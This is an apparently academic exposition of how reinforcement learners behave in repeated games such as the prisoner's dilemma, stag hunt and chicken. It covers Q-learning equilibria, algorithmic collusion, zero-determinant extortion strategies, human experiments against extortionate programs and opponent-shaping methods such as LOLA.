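The other payoff orders allow many more equilibria, though some exist only for certain payoffs and discount factors. Hawk-dove is another name for chicken.

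| Game | Possible equilibria | Conducive to mutual cooperation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 1 |
| Stag hunt | 16 | 11 |
| Hawk-dove | 17 | 1 |

In the stag hunt, greed is negative, so always cooperate is stable, and win-stay, lose-shift is stable for any γ. But always defect and grim trigger are also stable. Half of the 16 equilibria combine two different strategies. For example, tit-for-tat can pair with a player that repeats its own last move if γ is below (P − S)/(R − S), which is 1/3 with Littman and Stone's assurance payoffs. Below this threshold, a player that has defected by accident would lose more by cooperating while tit-for-tat defects than it would gain from the discounted payoffs of restored cooperation.

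In hawk-dove, the only equilibrium with mutual cooperation has both players using win-stay, lose-shift. It requires γ to exceed both (T − R)/(R − P) and (S − P)/(R − P). The second condition is needed because a player facing a defector must be willing to take P now instead of the larger S. With Littman and Stone's chicken payoffs, both thresholds are 1/4.

The other 16 equilibria in hawk-dove all pair different strategies. In 12 of them, one player defects on the other forever, and in the other four the players take turns. Always defect paired with always cooperate is stable at any discount factor. Remembering the last round therefore does not protect a learner from exploitation in hawk-dove, because cooperating is still the best reply to an opponent that always defects.

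The number of equilibria does not determine how often learners reach each one. Meylahn and Janssen mapped each strategy to its best reply. In the prisoner's dilemma, always defecting can be the best reply to any of the 16 strategies, depending on the payoffs and the discount factor. In the other two games, no strategy can be the best reply to more than five strategies. They take this as a sign that starting points divide more evenly among the equilibria in those games, but they did not measure how the starting points divide.

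Meylahn and Janssen also found cycles. In their version, both learners hold their strategies fixed for a long batch of rounds and then update at the same time. If one uses always defect and the other grim trigger, and γ is above grim trigger's threshold, each switches to the best reply to the other's old strategy, so they swap strategies after every batch. Meylahn and Janssen regard these cycles as an artefact of simultaneous updates and expect them to disappear when the learning rate falls over time.

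### From always defect to win-stay, lose-shift

Always defect is stable whenever win-stay, lose-shift is, so learners that start by defecting need some way to leave that strategy. In *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Bertrand, Duque and colleagues prove that learners can leave it if they have *optimistic starting values*, which are initial estimates higher than the payoffs their current strategy can deliver.

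This example uses *self-play*, in which both players choose their moves from the same table and each looks up the last round from its own point of view. The game is the investment game with g = 1.8, and the players learn with a discount factor of 0.6 and a learning rate of 0.1. The table initially ranks defection above cooperation after every outcome, the last round was mutual defection, and the players do not explore at first. Q(DD, C) is the estimated value of cooperating after mutual defection, and the other entries are written the same way.

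Three values matter in this example. Permanent mutual defection is worth P/(1 − γ) = 5, and permanent mutual cooperation is worth R/(1 − γ) = 9. Alternating between the two, starting with defection, is worth (P + γR)/(1 − γ²) = 6.5. The theorem places these conditions on the starting estimates:

| Condition | Purpose | What can happen otherwise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Q(DD, C) is above 5 | lets the pair leave always defect | defecting never looks worse than cooperating, so both defect for ever |
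| Q(DD, C) is below 6.5, and Q(DD, D) is below Q(CC, C) | keeps cooperation ahead after mutual defection | the pair may slip back to defecting |
| Q(CC, C) is above 6.5 | lets the pair stop alternating | both cooperate and defect in turn for ever |
| Q(CC, C) is below 9 | keeps the pair cooperating | steady cooperation lowers the estimate, possibly below the one for defecting |

A numerical example shows the three phases, using starting estimates chosen to meet the conditions. The rest follows from the update rule.

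| After round | Q(DD, D) | Q(DD, C) | Q(CC, D) | Q(CC, C) | What both players do next |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 7 | 6 | 8 | 7.5 | defect |
| 17 | 5.999 | 6 | 8 | 7.5 | alternate |
| 23 | 5.999 | 6.61 | 7.42 | 7.5 | cooperate |

At first both players defect, and only the estimate Q(DD, D) changes, falling towards 5. After 17 rounds it is just below Q(DD, C), so both players cooperate. They now follow *lose-shift*, cooperating only after mutual defection, and therefore alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection.

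During the alternation, Q(CC, D) falls towards 6.5, because defecting after mutual cooperation leads to another round of mutual defection. After six rounds it is below Q(CC, C), which has not changed. Both players now also cooperate after mutual cooperation, which makes their strategy win-stay, lose-shift. From then on Q(CC, C) rises towards 9, and nothing leads them to switch again.

As with M-Qubed, optimistic starting estimates make the learners abandon strategies that yield less than they expected. But the proof may not apply if the estimates are too high. M-Qubed's starting estimate would be 3.8/0.4 = 9.5 in this game, which violates the last condition.

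In the runs that Bertrand and colleagues plot, the pair failed to reach win-stay, lose-shift when any one of the conditions was broken. But the conditions are sufficient, not necessary. To get suitable estimates in practice, they suggest letting the players move at random first. In this game, random play gives estimates of about 7.25 for defecting and 7.05 for cooperating after every outcome. These estimates don't fully meet the second condition, but by the same arithmetic the pair still reaches win-stay, lose-shift in nine rounds.

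A second theorem covers players that explore. If they explore rarely enough and the learning rate α is small enough, they reach a cooperative strategy with probability as close to 1 as desired, in a number of rounds proportional to 1/α. The proof bounds how many exploratory moves are likely to occur on the way and how far each can shift an estimate. The theorem's definition of a cooperative strategy includes lose-shift, although a pair using it defects half the time. The theorem also does not show that the pair keeps cooperating forever after reaching such a strategy.

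Bertrand and colleagues tested combinations of learning and exploration rates with 100 runs of 2,000 rounds each. Lower values of both made cooperation more likely. With a 20% chance of making the lower-ranked move, no run cooperated. They attribute this to win-stay, lose-shift no longer being stable, but by their own formula it remains stable up to about 26% for these payoffs, so the frequent lower-ranked moves may have disrupted the learning instead. In runs without exploration, raising g from 1.75 to 1.9 made the pair reach cooperation sooner.

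### What the shared table leaves out

Self-play makes the problem much easier. With one table and no exploration, both players always make the same move, so neither ever receives T or S. The conditions on the starting estimates contain only R and P. The same steps would lead a pair to win-stay, lose-shift with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, where each player would gain by defecting. Bertrand and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that γ is above the threshold for win-stay, lose-shift. (They print this threshold once with T − P in the numerator, which would put it above 1 in every prisoner's dilemma; their proof uses T − R.)

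Without exploration, the two players act like a single learner that chooses one move for both and learns that two cooperators earn more than two defectors. Memoryless learners come close to this when their estimates rise and fall together, but here the set-up makes the coupling exact. The players receive the payoffs T and S only when one explores and the other does not.

The paper also tests *deep Q-learning*, which replaces the table with a neural network. The network had two layers and first played against a random opponent for about 500 iterations. It then played against itself while its exploration rate fell from 1/2 to 0.01. In the five runs shown, the agents went from always defecting to win-stay, lose-shift, which they reached around iteration 6,000.

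The agents took a different route from the one in the theorem. They first learned to cooperate after an opponent's defection, then after mutual defection and mutual cooperation, and learned to punish last. The outcome therefore does not seem to depend on passing through lose-shift. But these agents also shared one network, so the experiments do not test the main assumption.

### Separate learners and random fluctuations

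Barfuss and Meylahn (2023), in *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*, study two learners that each choose a move based on both players' last moves. They find that patience, low exploration, a small learning rate and the randomness of the learning process itself favour cooperation. This randomness arises because a learner updates its estimates from the particular rounds it plays. Meylahn and Janssen's equilibrium map excludes it by assuming infinitely long batches, in which chance averages out.

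According to Bertrand and colleagues' summary of these results, separate learners keep moving between several strategies but, on average, play win-stay, lose-shift most of the time. Cooperation thus seems to persist without a shared table, though less stably than the theorem describes.

Randomness helps these learners, although Xu and Zhao found that occasional exploration eventually leaves memoryless pairs in mutual defection. A plausible explanation is that win-stay, lose-shift players return to cooperation two rounds after a single accidental defection, so random disturbances may move learners out of defection more easily than out of cooperation. However, the small learning rates that favour cooperation also dampen the fluctuations, so more randomness is not always better.

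### Longer memories

Learners that remember more rounds can sustain many more outcomes. In *The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion*, Askenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues (2024) prove a version of the folk theorem for learning agents with *finite recall*, meaning they choose actions based on a fixed number of recent rounds.

As in the ordinary folk theorem, the players must be patient enough and each must get more than its security level. (The theorem uses the lowest payoff to which an opponent can hold a player by repeating one move, which equals the security level in the prisoner's dilemma.) If the players also remember enough rounds, some equilibrium comes as close as desired to any achievable pair of average payoffs above these levels. The equilibrium is *strict*, meaning that a player gets less if it deviates, whatever history the players remember.

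Suppose two independent Q-learners start with estimates close to the correct values for such an equilibrium. If their learning rates start small and shrink over time, they keep ranking the equilibrium's moves highest, with probability as close to 1 as desired. Askenazi-Golan and colleagues prove a similar result for a family of learners that includes policy-gradient methods.

The theorem covers exploitative outcomes too. For example, if one player always cooperates and the other cooperates every second round, they average 1.5 and 4 respectively. In the prisoner's dilemma, no pair of deterministic strategies that remember only the last round makes such an outcome stable, but patient learners with longer memories could stay close to it, because the exploited player would earn even less by defecting.

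The theorem also applies to always defect, which is a strict equilibrium, so learners that start close enough to it stay there. Askenazi-Golan and colleagues write that standard algorithms are "prone to discover" equilibria of this kind, including collusive ones. Their proof assumes that the learners start near an equilibrium, so it does not show that they would find one from elsewhere. They leave open how large the region around each equilibrium is, which would determine how often learners with ordinary starting values end up cooperating.

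## A fixed opponent that extorts a learner

In the prisoner's dilemma, an opponent that randomises and never changes its strategy can exploit a learner for as long as they play, even though no two deterministic memory-one strategies form a stable exploitative pair. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, describe memory-one strategies that make full cooperation the learner's best reply while the opponent keeps most of the gains. Bully does something similar in chicken by always defecting, but this does not work in the prisoner's dilemma.

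### How one player can link the two payoffs

A memory-one opponent cooperates with probability p_CC, p_CD, p_DC or p_DD, depending on the previous round's outcome, with the opponent's own move listed first. The shares of rounds that end in each outcome are v_CC, v_CD, v_DC and v_DD.

In a long game, the opponent cooperates equally often whether one starts counting at the first round or the second. It cooperates in a share v_CC + v_CD of rounds, and its strategy makes it cooperate in a share v_CC p_CC + v_CD p_CD + v_DC p_DC + v_DD p_DD of the rounds that follow. Setting these equal gives

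$$v_{CC}(p_{CC}-1) + v_{CD}(p_{CD}-1) + v_{DC}\,p_{DC} + v_{DD}\,p_{DD} = 0.$$

The learner influences the four shares, but the opponent alone chooses the numbers that multiply them. Suppose the opponent makes the number for each outcome equal a weighted sum of the two players' payoffs in that outcome, plus a constant. That total must then average zero over the game, which imposes a linear relation between the two average payoffs, whatever the learner does. Press and Dyson prove this with a determinant that the opponent can set to zero, so they call these strategies *zero-determinant strategies*. They also prove that a longer memory doesn't help the learner escape this relation.

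Equalizers, which fix the other player's payoff, are one example. Suppose the payoffs are T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, and the opponent cooperates with probability 3/4 after mutual cooperation, 1/4 after only the learner defects, 1/2 after only the opponent defects, and 1/4 after mutual defection. This holds the learner to an average of exactly 2. A learner that always defects gets 5 in a quarter of rounds and 1 in the rest, while one that always cooperates gets 3 in two-thirds of rounds and 0 in the rest. An equalizer can fix the learner's payoff anywhere between P and R, but it cannot fix its own.

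### The extortion formula

An extortioner wants its surplus over P to be χ times the learner's surplus, where χ (the *extortion factor*) is greater than 1. It therefore makes the four numbers proportional to its own surplus minus χ times the learner's, with a small positive constant φ setting the scale:

$$p_{CC} = 1-\varphi(\chi-1)(R-P), \qquad p_{CD} = 1-\varphi\,[(P-S)+\chi(T-P)],$$

$$p_{DC} = \varphi\,[(T-P)+\chi(P-S)], \qquad p_{DD} = 0.$$

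If s_E and s_L are the average payoffs of the extortioner and the learner, the first equation now becomes

$$s_E - P = \chi\,(s_L - P).$$

Press and Dyson's example has T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0 and χ = 3. The probabilities are valid for φ up to 1/13, and Press and Dyson use half that value, 1/26.

| Last round (extortioner, learner) | Extortioner's surplus | Learner's surplus | First minus 3 × second | Extortioner cooperates with probability |
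| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C, C | 2 | 2 | −4 | 1 − 4/26 = 11/13 |
| C, D | −1 | 4 | −13 | 1 − 13/26 = 1/2 |
| D, C | 4 | −1 | 7 | 7/26 |
| D, D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The extortioner in the last column does not look especially hostile. It usually returns cooperation, sometimes forgives a defection, and defects a little more often than a fair reciprocator would.

If the learner always cooperates, only the first and third rows occur. The extortioner then cooperates in a share x of rounds, where x = (11/13)x + (7/26)(1 − x), so x = 7/11. The learner averages 3 × 7/11 = 1.91, and the extortioner averages 3 × 7/11 + 5 × 4/11 = 3.73. The extortioner's surplus of 2.73 is 3 times the learner's surplus of 0.91, as required.

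The same calculation works for a learner that cooperates at random at a fixed rate:

| Learner cooperates | Extortioner cooperates | Learner earns | Extortioner earns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| never | never | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 25% | 14% | 1.28 | 1.83 |
| 50% | 29% | 1.52 | 2.56 |
| 75% | 46% | 1.73 | 3.20 |
| always | 64% | 1.91 | 3.73 |

With a higher factor, the extortioner takes more from a fully cooperative learner, but the learner has less reason to cooperate. At χ = 5, the extortioner gets 3.94 and the learner gets 1.59. As χ grows without limit, the extortioner's payoff approaches 4.33 and the learner's approaches 1, which the learner could get by defecting. At χ = 1 the two payoffs are equal, and tit-for-tat is one of the strategies with this factor. Two extortioners that play each other end up in mutual defection, because neither ever cooperates after a round in which both defected.

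### Why a learner gives in

Suppose that both players are defecting and the learner cooperates once. It loses P − S in that round. The extortioner then cooperates with probability p_DC, and since the learner is defecting again, the learner gets T instead of P. After each such round the extortioner cooperates again with probability p_CD. The expected number of these rounds is p_DC/(1 − p_CD), so the learner's total gain is

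$$(T-P)\,\frac{p_{DC}}{1-p_{CD}} - (P-S) \;=\; \frac{(T-S)(T+S-2P)}{(P-S)+\chi(T-P)}.$$

In the example, the learner gives up 1 and can expect to gain 4 for 7/13 of a round, for a net gain of about 1.15. Press and Dyson derive the same expression as the slope of the learner's payoff when it always defects. A learner that follows this slope starts to cooperate, and every improvement in its payoff raises the extortioner's payoff three times as much. The learner ends up exploited, although each step was in its own interest.

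Press and Dyson had only numerical evidence that the learner reaches full cooperation, which a positive first step does not guarantee. They ran a learner against an extortioner with χ = 5 under ten different assumptions about how easily the learner could change each of its probabilities, and it reached full cooperation every time.

Chen and Zinger later proved a stronger result, summarised by Mirani and McAvoy (2021) in *Payoff landscapes and the robustness of selfish optimization in iterated games*. An *adapting path* is any course of changes to the learner's strategy that keeps raising its payoff until the payoff reaches at least a local maximum. If 2P < T + S < 2R, every adapting path against a zero-determinant strategy with a positive χ leads to cooperation and the learner's highest available payoff. This holds wherever the learner starts and whatever its learning rule, provided that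 each change raises its long-run average payoff.

This proviso excludes Q0, which would probably mostly defect against an extortioner, as it did against Godfather.

Miyagawa, Mamiya and Ichinose (2022), in *Adapting paths against zero-determinant strategies in repeated prisoner's dilemma games*, extend the theorem to learners that discount future payoffs. They need the same condition on T + S, and a discount factor high enough for such strategies to exist. In the notation used here, γ must exceed both (T − R)/(T − P) and (P − S)/(R − S), which means 1/2 for payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. (The higher threshold of 2/3 for cooperating with tit-for-tat does not contradict this, because with these payoffs tit-for-tat is a zero-determinant strategy only when there is no discounting.)

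The proof uses the fact that the two players' payoffs rise and fall together, so it is enough to check how the learner's strategy affects the extortioner's payoff, which has a simpler formula. Raising the learner's probability of cooperating after any of the four outcomes never lowers either payoff. The probability of cooperating in the first round can fall for a while, but once the other four probabilities stop rising, it rises to 1 as well. In simulations, every random starting strategy led to cooperation, though sometimes slowly. One run with a discount factor just above the minimum took 9,841 updates, while another, with γ = 0.99 and a different opponent, took 247.

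### Why T + S has to exceed 2P

Together, the players earn T + S when their moves differ and 2P when both defect. The extortion formula makes their combined surplus over 2P equal to (1 + χ) times the learner's surplus over P, so the learner gains from a change only if their combined payoff rises. If T + S is below 2P, a learner that leaves mutual defection by cooperating alone first goes through rounds in which the two players together earn less.

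The standard payoffs satisfy the condition easily. Mirani and McAvoy use a prisoner's dilemma that does not, with R raised to 4 and P to 3. The last three rows below follow from the formulas above with χ = 3.

| | T, R, P, S = 5, 3, 1, 0 | T, R, P, S = 5, 4, 3, 0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| T + S | 5 | 5 |
| 2P | 2 | 6 |
| Learner's gain from cooperating once | +1.15 | −0.56 |
| Learner's payoff if both defect | 1 | 3 |
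| Learner's payoff if it always cooperates | 1.91 | 3.38 |

In the right-hand game, full cooperation is still the learner's best reply, but a learner that always defects cannot reach it through small improvements. This resembles an assurance game, and McAvoy and colleagues' condition for stag hunts is based on the same comparison.

Mirani and McAvoy ran a gradient learner against 100 zero-determinant opponents in this game, from 100 random starting strategies each. Every opponent drove the learner to mutual defection from some of those starts, on average about 15% of them. If T + S exceeds 2R, a learner can also get stuck in mutual cooperation, even though taking turns defecting would pay more.

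With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, opponents that do not use a zero-determinant strategy can also leave the learner stuck with a low payoff. One such opponent cooperates with probabilities 0.997, 0.005, 0.018 and 0.015, which makes it close to grim trigger. If the learner cooperated, it could earn 2.57 and the opponent would earn 3.29. But from about 61% of starting strategies, the learner ended up defecting and earned 1.06, while the opponent earned 0.99. An opponent that demands more than its share without using a zero-determinant strategy therefore risks this outcome, which a zero-determinant extortioner avoids. Mirani and McAvoy tried adding randomness to the learner's search, which helped overall but sometimes made the result worse.

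### Opponents that make extortion unprofitable

Everything so far assumes that the extortioner never changes its strategy. If it might, the learner has a reason to refuse. Refusing hurts both players, but the learner can hope that it will make the extortioner lower its factor. Press and Dyson compare this case to the *ultimatum game*, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other either accepts or rejects the offer, leaving both with nothing. If the extortioner's strategy is fixed, the learner gains nothing by refusing.

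In *Outlearning extortioners*, Chen and Fu (2023) reverse the roles by fixing the potential victim's strategy and letting the extortioner adjust χ to earn as much as it can. They call a strategy *unbending* if the extortioner's payoff against it doesn't depend on φ and falls whenever χ rises. Against an unbending strategy, the extortioner does best by lowering χ towards 1, where it behaves like tit-for-tat.

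Generous zero-determinant strategies are the easiest example. A generous player measures payoffs from R instead of P and makes its own shortfall a multiple of the other player's. Suppose that it falls short of 3 by twice as much as the extortioner does, so that s_G = 2s_E − 3, where s_G is its own payoff. The extortioner also imposes its relation, s_E − 1 = χ(s_G − 1). Only one pair of payoffs satisfies both:

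| Extortion factor | Extortioner earns | Generous player earns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 2.33 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 2.20 | 1.40 |
| 10 | 2.05 | 1.11 |

The extortioner still earns more than its opponent at every factor above 1, but less than it would by being fair. The generous player also gets less by refusing to give in. Against a factor of 3 it gets 1.40 instead of 1.91, and it makes up the loss only if the extortioner adapts.

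Other unbending strategies are not zero-determinant. *Unbending strategies shepherd cooperation and suppress extortion in spatial populations* (2024) identifies one, PSO Gambler, which an earlier project had found by machine optimisation. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, an extortioner does best against it by using an extortion factor of 1. In populations where players interact with their neighbours, PSO Gambler's long-run frequency stayed almost constant as extortioners raised their factor.

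An unbending player may also face opponents that are not extortioners. In *Steering control of payoff-maximizing players in adaptive learning dynamics*, Chen and Fu (2023) let the adaptive player use any reactive strategy in the game where cooperation costs c and gives the other player b. For one class of unbending opponents, they prove that the adaptive player earns most by always returning cooperation if b/c is at least the golden ratio, about 1.62. But the adaptive player may not learn to do this. For b = 1 and c = 1/2, they give an unbending strategy that cooperates with probabilities 1, 1/2, 0 and 1/8. By their formulas, an adaptive player that always defects earns 0.2 against this strategy. It would earn 0.5 by always returning cooperation, but any small change to its current strategy lowers its payoff.

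### Win-stay, lose-shift against an extortioner

Chen and Fu also count win-stay, lose-shift among the unbending strategies, and report that it can earn more than an extortioner when T + S < 2P. An extortioner normally earns at least as much as its opponent, because its surplus is a multiple of its opponent's. But if both surpluses are negative, the same multiple makes the extortioner's loss larger.

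Against an extortioner, win-stay, lose-shift soon stops reaching mutual cooperation. It offers to cooperate after every mutual defection, and the extortioner always defects at that point. The two then make different moves for one or more rounds before both defect again. Each cycle contains one round of mutual defection, one in which the extortioner defects on a cooperator, and on average p_DC/(1 − p_CD) rounds in which it cooperates with a defector. This gives the following payoffs:

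| Extortion factor | Extortioner, WSLS with payoffs 5, 3, 1, 0 | Extortioner, WSLS with payoffs 5, 4, 3, 0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| close to 1 | 2.00, 2.00 | 2.67, 2.67 |
| 3 | 2.36, 1.45 | 2.48, 2.83 |
| 10 | 2.56, 1.16 | 2.36, 2.94 |

In the right-hand game, where T + S is 5 and 2P is 6, win-stay, lose-shift scores higher than the extortioner, and a higher extortion factor lowers the extortioner's payoff. With the standard payoffs, a higher factor raises the extortioner's payoff, so by this calculation win-stay, lose-shift is unbending only when T + S < 2P.

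Coming out ahead is also a modest achievement here. Win-stay, lose-shift earns 2.83 against an extortioner with a factor of 3, less than the 3 it would get by always defecting or the 3.38 it would get by always cooperating. Even lowering the factor to 1 does not restore cooperation unless both players start by cooperating, because the extortioner still never cooperates after mutual defection.

### People facing extortionate and generous programs

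In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) tested whether people behave like the learners in the theory. Sixty first-year biology students in Kiel and Hamburg each played 60 rounds against one of four computer programs, for payoffs of €0.50, €0.30, €0.10 and €0. The students did not know how long the game would last or that they were playing a program.

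Two programs were extortionate and two were generous, with a strong version of each using a factor of 3 and a mild version using 1.5. The strong extortioner was Press and Dyson's example with φ set to its maximum of 1/13 instead of the midpoint.

| Program | People | Cooperates in round 1 | Cooperates after CC, CD, DC, DD | Program earned per round | People earned per round (calculated) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
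| Strong extortion | 16 | no | 0.692, 0, 0.538, 0 | €0.192 | €0.13 |
| Mild extortion | 14 | no | 0.857, 0, 0.786, 0 | €0.208 | €0.17 |
| Mild generosity | 14 | yes | 1, 0.077, 1, 0.154 | €0.235 | €0.26 |
| Strong generosity | 16 | yes | 1, 0.182, 1, 0.364 | €0.237 | €0.28 |

The extortionate programs earned more than the people they played, as the theory requires. But the strong extortioner earned only roughly half of the approximately €0.37 a round it would have earned from a fully cooperative person. The generous programs earned less than their opponents but over 18% more than the extortionate programs.

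People cooperated in 34.2% of rounds with the extortionate programs and in 67.7% with the generous ones. With generous programs, cooperation rose from 53.0% in the first ten rounds to 76.0% in the last ten. With extortionate programs, it went from 30.3% to 39.7%, a change that was not statistically significant. By the last ten rounds, a third of the people playing extortionate programs never cooperated, compared with one in 30 of those playing generous programs.

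Hilbe and colleagues interpret this as costly punishment. Cooperating 10% less with the strong extortioner cost a participant €0.011 a round and the program €0.029. More than half of the participants said afterwards that equality affected their decisions. With a generous program, full cooperation gives the highest payoff and an equal split, but with an extortioner the highest payoff comes with the most unequal split. Participants also tended to reciprocate, cooperating 81.1% of the time after the program cooperated and 22.0% after it defected.

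Sixty rounds may also have been too few for people to learn that cooperating earns more. Hilbe and colleagues reply that the generous programs were just as complex and offered similar incentives, yet people learned to cooperate with them. This reply is not fully convincing because the programs differed in how hard it was to start cooperating. The generous ones opened with cooperation and sometimes resumed it after mutual defection, whereas a person facing an extortionate program first had to cooperate alone and get nothing.

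*Dynamics of Human Cooperation in Economic Games* (Spanknebel and Pawelzik, 2015) describes a simulated player with no concern for fairness. The player has one probability of cooperating after the opponent cooperates and another after the opponent defects, and each payoff makes the move that earned it more likely in the same situation. Mutual defection pays €0.10 and so reinforces defection, while cooperating alone pays nothing and reinforces nothing. Against a generous program, the simulated player's cooperation rose from 47% to 76%, much as people's did. Against an extortionate program, it fell from 47% to 24%, whereas people's cooperation rose slightly, if at all.

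The model also predicted individuals' cooperation in the last ten rounds fairly well from their first ten. So a learning rule that gets stuck can explain much of the result, but people who dislike unequal outcomes might produce similar data. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* reanalyses data from an experiment of this kind and casts doubt on whether selfish learning can fully explain how people adapt.

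Later experiments had people play the extortioner. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, extortionate players earned significantly less than generous players in another treatment when a €10 bonus was excluded. Their partners resisted by defecting, but the extortioners did not become more cooperative, so a partner who refused to give in would have gained nothing by it.

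Extortion succeeds among people under some conditions. D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, found that attempts at extortion worked only in games where extortionate strategies formed part of a Nash equilibrium, and destroyed cooperation in the others. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, where one side had more power than the other, 13 of the 29 stronger players in one treatment were extortionate. These players earned 27.1 cents a round and their partners earned 16.1, while the other stronger players earned 22.1.

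## Agents trained to influence each other's learning

The earlier extortioners had fixed strategies, and only the other player learned. When both players follow the gradient of their own payoff in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, they usually end up defecting. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, trained 50 pairs of such naive learners with payoffs T = 0, R = −1, P = −2 and S = −3. The pairs averaged −1.98 a round, close to the −2 for mutual defection. Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022), in *COLA*, note that several gradient methods more sophisticated than naive learning also end in mutual defection from random starting points.

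### Why naive learners stop cooperating

The simplest learner adjusts a single probability of cooperating. Its gradient is minus the average gain from defecting, which depends on greed, fear and how often the opponent cooperates. In the prisoner's dilemma that gain is always positive, so both learners lower their probability of cooperating to zero. Singh, Kearns and Mansour (2013), in *Nash Convergence of Gradient Dynamics in General-Sum Games*, prove more generally that when two such learners take very small steps in any two-by-two game, their average payoffs converge to those of a one-shot Nash equilibrium. The prisoner's dilemma has only one such equilibrium, mutual defection.

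With other payoff orders, the outcome depends on the agents' starting probabilities of cooperating. With Littman and Stone's payoffs and equal learning rates, two agents playing assurance end up cooperating if these probabilities add up to more than 1. In chicken, the agent that starts out more likely to cooperate ends up always cooperating, while the other always defects.

Foerster and colleagues' learners could do better than this because their full memory-one strategies let them reciprocate. Adding 2 to each of their payoffs gives T = 2, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −1, so cooperating costs c = 1 and gives the other player b = 2. Cooperation is then worthwhile when the opponent's degree of reciprocity exceeds c/b = 1/2, the same threshold as in Wolfe and Plotkin's simulations. Random opponents usually reciprocate less than this, so each learner tends to cooperate less, even in reply to cooperation,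 which removes any reason the other had to cooperate.

Either learner would gain in the long run by reciprocating more, since its opponent would then learn to cooperate. But that gain comes only after the opponent's next update, so the naive gradient, which treats the opponent as fixed, leaves it out.

### Adding the opponent's next step

*Learning with opponent-learning awareness*, or LOLA, puts the opponent's next update into the calculation. Write V₁ and V₂ for the two players' expected discounted payoffs, and θ₁ and θ₂ for the parameters of their strategies. A naive learner climbs V₁(θ₁, θ₂). A LOLA learner climbs V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = η∇₂V₂ is the step a naive opponent with learning rate η would take next. For small steps, the update with learning rate δ is

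$$\theta_1 \leftarrow \theta_1 + \delta\,\nabla_1 V_1 + \delta\eta\,(\nabla_2 V_1)^{\top}\,\nabla_1\nabla_2 V_2 .$$

The first term is the naive gradient. The extra term multiplies two quantities: how much a change in the opponent's strategy would affect the learner's payoff and how the learner's strategy alters the direction in which the opponent changes.

A simplified case shows the effect. Suppose that the learner cooperates with probability p after the opponent cooperates and with probability q after it defects, while the opponent has a single probability of cooperating, currently 1/2. With b = 2 and c = 1, the opponent's payoff rises with its own cooperation at a rate of 2(p − q) − 1. Raising p or lowering q therefore makes the opponent cooperate more. If p and q start out equal and η is 0.25, the terms are:

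| | Effect on p | Effect on q |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Naive gradient | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Extra term | +1 | −1 |
| Total | +0.5 | −1.5 |

The naive learner becomes less likely to cooperate, whether its opponent cooperated or defected. The LOLA learner also becomes less likely to cooperate after a defection, but it becomes more likely to cooperate after cooperation, which moves it towards tit-for-tat. This requires the learner to remember its opponent's move. If the learner, like its opponent, had only one probability of cooperating, the opponent would lose 1 by cooperating whatever the learner did, and LOLA's extra term would be zero.

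In Foerster and colleagues' experiments, pairs of LOLA learners averaged −1.06 and mostly learned strategies consistent with tit-for-tat. When the learners had to estimate their gradients from sampled games, the average was −1.17. The researchers had not built tit-for-tat into the method, and its emergence surprised them, according to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a retrospective on surprising results in machine learning.

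Foerster and colleagues also paired different learning rules. Second-order LOLA assumes that its opponent is a LOLA learner.

| Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 1 earns | Player 2 earns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Naive | Naive | −1.99 | −1.99 |
| LOLA | Naive | −1.28 | −1.54 |
| LOLA | LOLA | −1.04 | −1.04 |
| Second-order LOLA | Naive | −1.46 | −1.46 |
| Second-order LOLA | LOLA | −1.17 | −1.14 |

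Switching from naive learning to LOLA increases an agent's reward whether its opponent is a naive learner or a LOLA learner. Choosing between these two rules is therefore not a social dilemma, although the game the agents play is. Second-order LOLA does worse against a LOLA learner than LOLA does. Foerster and colleagues caution that an opponent that searches more widely than a gradient method might still exploit LOLA.

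Naive learners and LOLA learners also played the Coin Game, a small grid world where a player gets 1 point for taking any coin, but the other player loses 2 points if the coin is of the other player's colour. Naive learners took coins regardless of colour. About 80% of the coins that LOLA learners took were of their own colour, falling to about 60% when each had to infer the other's strategy from its behaviour.

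### What LOLA assumes about the opponent

Basic LOLA needs the opponent's parameters, payoffs and learning rule. If the learner has to model the opponent instead, its update depends on how it parameterises the model, so two models that predict the same behaviour can produce different updates. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) removes this problem by penalising changes in behaviour rather than in parameters.

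LOLA is also inconsistent when both players use it, because each wrongly assumes the other is a naive learner. Higher-order versions do not always fix this, since the sequence of updates may fail to converge. Willi and colleagues trained neural networks to produce a pair of updates in which each player correctly anticipates the other's. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, these consistent learners got close to the highest possible total payoff, but they did not learn tit-for-tat.

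Researchers had suspected that this inconsistency also made LOLA learners move away from stable solutions of the underlying game. Willi and colleagues prove that consistent updates can do the same, so correcting LOLA's false assumption does not necessarily fix this fault. The correction also does not explain why LOLA learners cooperated.

### Extortion as a step towards cooperation

In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) used memory-one strategies and the payoffs 2, 1, 0 and −1, and computed the gradients exactly. Their learning-aware agent maximises its total payoff over a period in which its naive opponent updates many times.

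The agent learned to extort the naive learner, even if it began by always defecting. Unlike random strategies, its strategies were close to the zero-determinant extortion strategies of Press and Dyson. They don't match exactly because the agent's objective also includes its payoffs while the opponent is still learning.

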